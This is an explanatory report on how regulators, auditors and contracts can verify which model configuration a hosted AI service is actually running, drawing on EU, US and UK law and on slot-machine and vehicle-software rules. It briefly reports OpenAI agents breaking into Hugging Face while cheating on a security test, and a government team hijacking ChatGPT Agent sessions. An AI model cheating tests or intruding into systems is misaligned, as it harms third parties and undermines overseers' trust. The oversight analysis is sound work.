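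If the provider binds every response to a configuration, the auditor can rely much less on statistics. *Trust from afar* proposes a zero-knowledge proof that ties each response to a model whose identity the provider has committed to in advance. Such proofs are still far too slow for ordinary traffic at the scale of commercial models, so a signature from an attested environment is more practical. The auditor and the customers would then hold signed hashes for the answers they received, and could compare the hashes without reading anyone's conversations.

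Ristea and Mavroudis propose two methods, prompt-based tests and attestation. They would use the tests for continuous monitoring, but think only attestation can deal with deliberate concealment. They also say that attestation offers no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

Employees can reveal the condition under which a system behaves differently, which random requests almost never find. In the political dispute example, someone who knew the region, the type of account and the topic could reduce a search of 150,000 requests to a handful. An employee could also hand over the hidden prompt or score policy. If the provider publishes its hashes in a log, the auditor can check the file against them. If none matches, either the file is not genuine or the provider ran something it had not declared. Replaying real answers using the file could help show which.

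Employees who report cheating on tests take a considerable risk. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee went against supervisors' instructions in August 2015 and told Californian regulators that the cars behaved differently in tests, about two weeks before the company formally admitted it. AI auditors can expect similar help only if employees have a safe way to report to them, with protection from dismissal and from confidentiality agreements that would forbid such reports.

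## Legal powers to inspect deployed systems

The wording of the law determines whether an authority has the leverage over an AI provider that regulators had over Volkswagen. The most important details are who may inspect, whether inspectors can reach the running configuration or only documents and a test copy, whether the provider must report changes, and what the penalties are for refusing or answering falsely. The European Union's AI Act gives inspectors by far the widest access, while the American state laws rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves.

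### Models, systems and authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, from AI systems, the products built around them. Harbour, the imaginary shopping assistant, is a system, and the language model inside it is a general-purpose model. The Act covers anyone who places either on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

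Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed who supervises which AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office now has sole authority over systems built on a model that the provider, or another company in its group, developed. It has the same authority over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sectors, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems used by police forces and banks.

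If Harbour's provider trained its own model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the assistant. If a start-up built Harbour on another company's model, a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises only the model. If someone investigating a high-risk system can't get information about its model, they may ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

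A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's control can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. xAI's faulty update of July 2025 ran for 16 hours, and Anthropic's longest fault that summer lasted about six weeks. Either faulty configuration could have been gone before the Office replied, so an investigation would depend on what the provider had kept.

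### Access to a general-purpose model

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them against developers of the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The first tool is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can demand the technical documentation the Act requires and anything else they need to assess compliance. For Harbour's model, that could include hashes of the weights and a history of changes to them. Officials get only the provider's own account, and the provider remains responsible if it is false or incomplete, even if its lawyers sent it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the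 enforcement structure.

Evaluating a model directly is harder to justify than requesting information about it. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows an evaluation to check compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It therefore doesn't support random spot checks of compliance. The AI Office must also consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, before any evaluation.

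Once an evaluation begins, the possible access is very broad. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives its entry into force as 10 August 2026. The Commission can request access to

- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
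- the state of the system during an interaction, with the ability to change it;
- everything that the provider's own employees can reach.

The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and volume of access, which matters for statistical tests. An evaluator who needs 8,700 answers to detect a 5% diversion of traffic can't rely on an account limited to a few hundred requests a day.

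It is less clear whether the power to inspect covers the whole deployed configuration. Access to the hosting infrastructure and the system's live state suggests that it does. But Article 92 concerns "the general-purpose AI model", and a provider could argue that its router, misuse filter and hidden prompt belong to the product rather than the model. The regulation also does not require the provider to open the copy that serves customers, so evaluators might see only a server set up for them.

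The Commission can largely settle these points in advance, because each access decision must specify the components, technical means and conditions. A well-drafted decision would name the production servers, let the evaluators choose among them, and require the manifest in force on the day of access. When the same company makes both the model and the product, officials can also use their separate powers over AI systems.

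Under one clause, the Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This stops the company from studying the test questions afterwards, although its servers could still recognise an official account as a request arrives. It also removes the records needed to replay the requests on a trusted copy, so the evaluators should store each request, answer and seed themselves.

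Two clauses on submitting information could help auditors. The first requires providers to sign electronic submissions with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. If the Commission can't verify the signature, it treats the document as never received. The second allows information to be shared in real time or near real time, by a method and for a period that the Commission defines. Officials could use this clause to receive each new manifest when the provider deploys it, though the regulation doesn't mention manifests.

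The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert's independence. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

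### Inspecting a system

In July 2026, the AI Office gained new powers over the AI systems it supervises. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, it can order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. This power clearly applies to the deployed product, so an order can cover Harbour's prompt, filters, score policy and routing as well as the weights. The Office can also order the company to keep data and documents, and can appoint independent auditors.

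During an on-site inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff and seal rooms or records. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is needed.

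The Office also has the general powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. Under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on such checks, authorities can acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, says in its preamble that the Office may use general powers that the new articles do not specify. Undercover sampling appears to be one of them.

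If the undercover rule covers hosted services, an official could open an ordinary Harbour account under another name, ask about running shoes and compare the answers with those given to a known inspector. The Office can use its powers before opening an investigation and has to notify the company only when it opens one. But the undercover rule was written for physical goods, and a provider might dispute that an answer from a hosted service is a product sample.

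Inspectors can access a high-risk system's source code only after showing that they need it to assess compliance and that tests based on the data and documentation were not enough. Officials who want to compel a company to provide information must request it by formal decision, because the company need not answer a "simple request". A false answer to either kind of request can bring a fine.

### What refusing or lying costs

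*Article 75c* sets the penalties for systems under the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Article 101* sets those for general-purpose models. The table shows both sets of penalties for a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion.

| Conduct | Legal maximum | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing access to a general-purpose model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
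| False or misleading information about a general-purpose model | The same | €300 million |
| Disobeying an order to give access to a system | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
| False or misleading information about a system | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | €100 million |
| Continuing to refuse an inspection of a system | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, per day | About €1.4 million a day |

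For a system, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is a third of the maximum for refusing access. A provider with something to hide might therefore do better to answer falsely than to refuse, unless officials have a good chance of finding out. Officials are much more likely to find out if they can compare the answer with a logged hash, an attestation or a replayed response. The provider could face a separate fine for whatever it was hiding.

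The company's daily penalties of €1.4 million would take about seven months to add up to the largest single fine. Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a model provider. Steps such as a request for access restart the period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A retention order can't recover weights or prompts that the provider deleted before receiving it. The Commission can therefore fine a provider over a configuration from several years ago, even though the law doesn't clearly require anyone to have kept it.

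### High-risk systems and substantial modification

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

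Suppose a recruitment tool rejects applicants who score below 0.50. If the provider documents in advance that the threshold may move between 0.45 and 0.55, and assesses that range, a move to 0.54 is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. A move to 0.60 is outside the range and requires a new assessment if it affects compliance with, for example, the accuracy requirements. An authority needs a record of both the range and the live value to check that the provider has stayed within the range.

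The provider assesses most of these tools itself, so it also decides whether a change is substantial, and it need not notify the authority of every edit. If a notified body (an independent testing organisation) has issued a certificate, the provider must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. The Act also requires providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but these need not contain everything needed to recompute an answer.

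According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Providers must also give these authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, remotely where appropriate.

Most of the duties these authorities would check do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

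The exemption makes a dated record of a system's configuration valuable. If a recruitment tool was on sale in November 2027 and an applicant complains in 2029, the authority has to decide whether the tool's design has changed significantly since 2 December 2027. The authority could list the altered parts within minutes if a manifest had been logged on that date, but would otherwise have to reconstruct the old system from documents the provider chose to keep. A provider that expects to rely on the exemption also has a reason to publish a hash of its configuration before the deadline.

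### When the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and applies its strictest rules to those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can cover a chatbot that is part of a designated platform, so the Commission can examine Grok as part of X. A chatbot's search function might also count as a search engine in its own right. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold.

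The DSA gives the Commission inspection powers similar to the AI Office's, including the power to order access to databases and algorithms. A designated company must also pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. It must assess its risks annually, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The pre-launch assessment is the closest EU law comes to requiring advance review of changes to a consumer chatbot, though it covers new features more clearly than an edited prompt or a brand bonus.

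The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or 1% for supplying incorrect information. In January 2026, after reports about Grok's sexualised images, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. Such an order can preserve evidence of a configuration while the provider is still changing it.

The DSA and the AI Act can both apply to one chatbot, which complicates enforcement. Under the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, assessment of AI built into a designated platform starts with the DSA's risk assessments and audits, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The preamble also requires the company's consent before officials use information obtained under one Act to enforce the other. The Commission might therefore be unable to enforce the AI Act using a prompt history it obtained from X under the DSA.

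### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

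The Act requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act does not define "substantially", but each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to require a report. A separate clause requires the developer to publish any "material" change to the framework itself within 30 days, with its reasons.

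The report contains basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. It does not identify the configuration. If Harbour's provider edited the hidden prompt or added a brand bonus, it could reasonably say that it had not modified the model. Whether compressing the weights counts as a modification is less clear, and would probably depend on the developer's own framework.

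SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a company or inspect its live system. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition covers events such as deaths, injuries and loss of control, so neither Grok's altered prompts nor Anthropic's routing fault would have qualified. The Act protects certain employees who work on safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This could help an employee expose dangerous concealment, but not ordinary commercial concealment.

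New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements. A permanent office could build the expertise to request configuration records, but the Act still relies mainly on companies' own safety protocols and reports.

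Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. How much these would reveal about deployed systems depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. An auditor who reads a company's safety framework and interviews its staff could confirm that a change procedure exists without looking at a production server. A yearly visit would also cover only the configurations running at the time, but a signed change log would let the auditor examine the rest of the year.

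Two other California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify AI developers, who would then have a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The certifying organisation could require access to the live system as a condition of its certificate. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. These rules could make auditors more trustworthy, but an enrolled auditor would still need a contract or another law to access a provider's systems.

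### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute comparable to the EU's. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, often before release, but it relies on agreement with the developers and has no legal power to compel access.

Two other regulators do have powers over some chatbots. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can issue an assessment notice requiring an organisation to let the office's staff enter premises, inspect equipment and watch how it processes personal data. Chatbot conversations usually contain personal data. The office can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But because its remit is personal data, it would have difficulty justifying an inspection to look for compressed weights.

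Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share content with one another. Ofcom can require a service to let it watch its systems and algorithms operate remotely in real time, including during a test that Ofcom has set. Few laws describe the inspection of a running system so directly. But Ofcom must give the service at least seven days' notice, and a provider could remove a brand bonus in far less time. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and knowingly giving Ofcom false information can be a crime.

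### How regulators check slot machines

Gambling regulators have long faced a similar problem. A slot machine's program determines how often it pays out, the casino makes more money if the program pays out less than the approved version, and a player can't tell the difference.

Play alone is a poor test. Suppose a machine should return 95% of the money staked but actually returns 94%. Payouts vary enormously, and a standard deviation of ten times the stake is typical of a game with large jackpots. For 5% significance and 80% power, the number of spins needed is

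n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 0.01² ≈ 7.8 million

At ten spins a minute, that would take about 18 months of continuous play. An inspector can compare the program itself with the approved one in minutes:

1. A manufacturer submits the program to the regulator or an approved laboratory, which examines the source code and tests the game.
2. The laboratory computes a hash of each approved file. The industry calls this value a signature, although nobody signs anything with a private key.
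3. An inspector visits the casino, opens the locked cabinet, and either connects a checking device or removes the storage chip and reads it on separate equipment.
4. The inspector compares the result with the approved list. If they differ, the regulator can take the machine out of service and act against the casino's licence.

GLI-11, a widely used standard from the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, requires gambling machines to let an outside device check their files. The machines also check their own files, but inspectors don't have to rely on that result. In Nevada, inspectors can enter gaming premises, examine the equipment and seize it. They choose which machines on the floor to inspect, so neither the casino nor the manufacturer can keep a special machine for inspections.

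The method has caught cheating operators, but a regulator's employee has also abused it. In the late 1980s, Nevada regulators found that American Coin, which ran machines in bars and shops, had programmed video poker games to withhold top jackpots, and the company lost its licence. A few years later, Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, used his access to alter machines so that they paid out when someone inserted coins in a certain sequence. Auditors therefore need to protect their reference values and tools from their own staff. Such tampering is harder when two organisations keep separate copies.

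When casinos began to reconfigure gaming machines from a central server, Nevada required a machine to stand idle for several minutes before the change and to show players a notice that the change was happening.

### How vehicle rules track software updates

Authorities approve cars before sale by testing a representative vehicle, a process called type approval. Software updates can later change the braking or steering that was tested, so UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, regulates the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

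The manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. To get one, it must show the authority that it can identify every software version relevant to an approval, store data for checking each version's integrity, and record which vehicles receive which update. For each update, it assesses whether the change affects anything in the approval.

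If an update to a car's steering software only fixes a display fault, the manufacturer records its reasoning and installs the update. If the update changes how the steering responds, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval before installing it. The identifier for the approved steering software then changes too.

This identifier is the RXSWIN, or "Rx software identification number". The X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation, so the identifier for steering, which is covered by Regulation 79, is R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port. A manufacturer that doesn't store it in the car must declare the software versions to the authority and keep the declaration up to date.

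The number is weaker evidence than a casino inspector's hash, because the manufacturer assigns it and the car's own electronics report it. A dishonest manufacturer could change the steering software without changing the number, just as an AI provider could sign an old manifest. The system therefore relies on the authority being able to examine the manufacturer's records, test vehicles bought on the open market and withdraw approval. EU law also allows fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

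### Where AI services differ

Both schemes rely on an approved version and an authority that can stop sales or operation. Most AI services have no approved version, and they also differ in other ways that would make either scheme hard to copy outright.

| | Slot machine | Vehicle | Hosted AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the software runs | On the casino floor | In the customer's car | In the provider's data centres |
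| How often it changes | Rarely, with prior approval | Occasionally, by recorded update | Often, with several versions live at once |
| What the version identifies | The whole game program | Software behind an approved function | Only the fixed parts, since each request adds new text |
| Who produces the evidence | The inspector's device | The car and the manufacturer's records | Usually the provider |

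The most obvious obstacle to strict prior approval is how often providers edit prompts. If Harbour's provider edited the prompt twice a week and each approval took a month, about nine edits would be awaiting approval at any time. The provider could not make quick corrections, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt, so a fault could last longer.

A deeper difference is that an assistant's software assembles text for each request, and no list of approved hashes could include that text. A casino inspector can hash a complete game, because the program determines everything except the random numbers.

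A workable rule could apply each scheme to a different part of the configuration. Regulators could approve hashes of the weights, serving code and score policy, as gaming regulators do for slot-machine programs, and inspectors could check them on machines they choose. Prompt templates, filters and experiments could follow the vehicle model, in which the authority approves the change process and the provider classifies, records and signs each update. The provider would also store a hash of the text assembled for each request when it answers. An inspector could then check every component behind a disputed answer, without the regulator having to approve every edit.

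### What no law yet requires

None of these laws requires hardware attestation or a declared reference distribution. Ansari's survey of rules based on training compute, which covered the EU, the UK and a revoked American order, found none that attached obligations to inference. The EU could demand some of this evidence case by case, by specifying attested servers in an access decision or by ordering a system's provider to hand over stored outputs from an earlier configuration. But a provider that had never built the capability to produce such evidence could answer that it had none, and officials would have little basis for a penalty because no general rule required that capability.

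Trade secret rules affect how much the public learns. EU officials and their experts must keep business secrets confidential, but a company can't withhold material from them just because it contains such secrets. If the company fails to identify or justify a claimed secret by the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company accused of a breach can send named outside lawyers and experts to examine documents that other parties supplied, but those advisers may not show the documents to their client. In California, a developer can remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A customer of Harbour would learn little from either procedure unless it ended in a published decision.

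Users' privacy is harder to protect during an inspection than during an audit of a training run. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users directly, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. The EU's power to examine data on any medium is wide enough to include stored conversations, though officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. But few users of a shopping assistant would expect a regulator to read their questions. Giving officials only the scores from a replay would reduce the intrusion.

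Hosting a system outside the EU limits physical inspection. The AI Act applies to a provider in California, and the provider's EU representative must supply what the Commission lawfully requests about a general-purpose model. But AI Office inspectors can enter only premises in the Union. If Harbour's servers are in Virginia, the inspectors can't choose a machine, connect their own equipment or seal the room, as a casino inspector could. They can demand remote access and fine a provider that refuses, but the provider controls what a remote connection shows them. An attestation signed by the chip would be most useful here, if someone independent controls physical access to the servers.

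## Audit contracts and the terms of access

Even the EU's AI Office, which has the widest legal powers, inspects a provider only occasionally and for stated reasons. An auditor who wants to check a service every week needs the provider's agreement. That agreement determines what the auditor can see, when they can test and how much they can publish, and so far AI companies have largely set its terms.

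### What outside evaluators see today

Most outside evaluation takes place shortly before a model's release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators had only black-box access through an API at the end of 2025. A few received early access, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Each contract was negotiated separately and kept confidential, and the reports that companies publish with new models sometimes did not name the evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and the private laboratories METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model.

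METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of autonomous AI, has had some of the deepest access. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint pilot in those two months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control.

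Access of this kind can still be brief. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside investigators worked on site for six days in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, and one investigator said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details.

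Government institutes have tested products as well as models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. CAISI had early access, then attacked the released system and found two security flaws. By combining these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, its team could take over a user's session about half the time. The UK AI Security Institute also worked with OpenAI, testing its safeguards against biological misuse.

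### Whether the tested model is the one users get

CAISI could be sure that its findings applied to the released product because it had tested that product. An evaluator who tests only a pre-release version usually can't be sure of this. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, identifies the models it evaluated by product names such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the fingerprints collected by Ristea and Mavroudis showed that one name can cover many configurations.

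Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift and warn against treating a staging version as equivalent to the live one. Evaluators also often switch off the safety filters to see what the model could do if the filters failed. This is a sensible way to measure the worst case, but the provider never intends to serve that configuration.

A provider could close much of this gap by signing one manifest for the test version and another at launch. If Harbour's two manifests differed only in the system prompt and the filter threshold, the evaluator would know to repeat the refusal tests and could keep the results that depend only on the weights, such as whether the unfiltered model can write working attack code.

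Without manifests, the evaluator can repeat some of the pre-release prompts on the public service after launch and use a test such as Gao's to compare the two sets of answers. If the evaluator ran the pre-release tests with the filters off, however, the comparison will show a difference even when the provider has done nothing wrong.

### The levels of assurance in Frontier AI Auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), defines an audit as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit's conclusion depends on the company's word. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very rough.

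| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor receives | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, filters that can be switched off, some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Logits, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
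| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections by several teams | Unknown evasion methods; compromised chips |

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them, including which system they are testing. Starting at AAL-2, they verify that the system they examined is the one in service. At AAL-3, automated monitoring continuously checks for changes, and a certificate is no longer valid after a material change.

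Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies invested heavily.

The levels combine several questions that an auditor could answer separately. Hardware attestation appears at AAL-4 because the paper addresses hidden training runs and treaties between states, which require evidence about all of a company's computers. Showing which model answered a customer is a much smaller task, and specialist hosts of open-weight models already sell attested services. A contract could therefore require signatures on responses now, even if the rest of the audit reached only AAL-1.

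### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 reports cover

Large customers often ask an AI company for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate. For either one, an independent examiner assesses how the company manages its systems.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is required, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

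Suppose Harbour's provider recorded 400 changes in a year and its accountant checks 25 of them for approval. If eight changes went live without approval, the sample has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. A change made outside the approval system might not be on the list, so the accountant may need to compare the list with the deployment records to find it. The person who altered Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed the review process, so a list of reviewed changes would not have included that edit.

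ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certification body checks that the organisation has these and follows them. Certificates generally last three years, with yearly visits in between. One control covers event logging while a system is in use, but the organisation decides what to log.

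Neither examination links an answer to the configuration that produced it. If a customer asked Harbour a question at 14:07 on 3 November, the accountant can report that the company normally reviews prompt changes, but not which prompt the model was using then. The reports are still useful because they can cover who has access to the signing key, and a signed manifest proves little if anyone in the company can use that key. A provider could also ask its accountant to test the software that generates the manifests, which would give outsiders some evidence that the manifests come from the live files.

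### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same pledge. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord as reported does not require the auditor to check what a company's servers are running, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

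Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

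Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, goes further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms for Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, are the best documented of the four.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
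|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Own conclusions; OpenAI can restrict the evidence that Apollo publishes |

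OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can suggest names. Under terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

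Anthropic has therefore largely kept its pledge with one evaluator, but SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has not yet given anyone the employee-level access that Altman promised. It said in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

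None of the four OpenAI agreements appears to cover the service that customers use. OpenAI says the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". At Anthropic, METR may well be able to read the live prompts and routing rules, but its published reviews cover topics such as misalignment and automated research. METR has no access to customer data, so it could not randomly sample real answers and recompute them. Any audit of the deployed configuration would need a separate agreement.

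### What governments require as customers

A government can set conditions for the AI it buys that the law doesn't impose on every provider. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs American agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A vendor can show that it is open about any ideological judgements in its model by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. The order directs officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

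A White House budget office memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025, encourages contract terms under which vendors notify an agency before adding new AI features or components to a system it has bought.

These terms are a weaker check on configuration than they appear. The prompt is one of several documents a vendor may choose to disclose, so an agency may not receive it. Even if it does, the deployed model may be using a different one, as Grok was in July 2025. An edit to an existing prompt also may not count as a new feature. An agency could fix both problems by asking for the prompt's hash in a signed manifest and a new manifest after every edit. It can already make the vendor pay the cost of replacing it, a remedy that private customers often lack.

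### Scope and notice of changes

A contract for auditing Harbour has to define what the auditor may examine. The definition should cover "every configuration that the provider has declared, and any other that has answered a customer". If it names only "Harbour" or "the Harbour model", the provider can argue that a router or filter falls outside it. If it covers only the configurations in signed manifests, it excludes undeclared ones, which the auditor most needs to find. The provider should also list the previews, regional versions and custom versions that it excludes, with reasons, so that readers don't assume the audit covered them.

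The notice clause should require the provider's software to log each new manifest before the provider uses that configuration to serve customers. The auditor gets the log entry automatically and doesn't have to approve it. For a planned change that the provider considers material, such as new weights, the contract could require five working days' warning. In an emergency, the provider could make the change at once and explain it within 24 hours.

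The auditor also needs the right to test the provider's judgement of which changes are material. A provider that edits its prompt twice a week makes 104 changes a year. If it has wrongly labelled five of them immaterial, an auditor who examines a random 26 has a 77% chance of finding at least one of the five.

### Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts

Many services prohibit automated requests or multiple accounts in their terms of use. The contract should waive these rules for the auditor and protect the auditor from legal claims over good-faith testing. The provider should promise not to look for the auditor's accounts, treat them differently or close them for sending test prompts. The auditor can give a sealed list of the accounts to an independent third party, which would open it if the two sides later disputed which requests came from the auditor.

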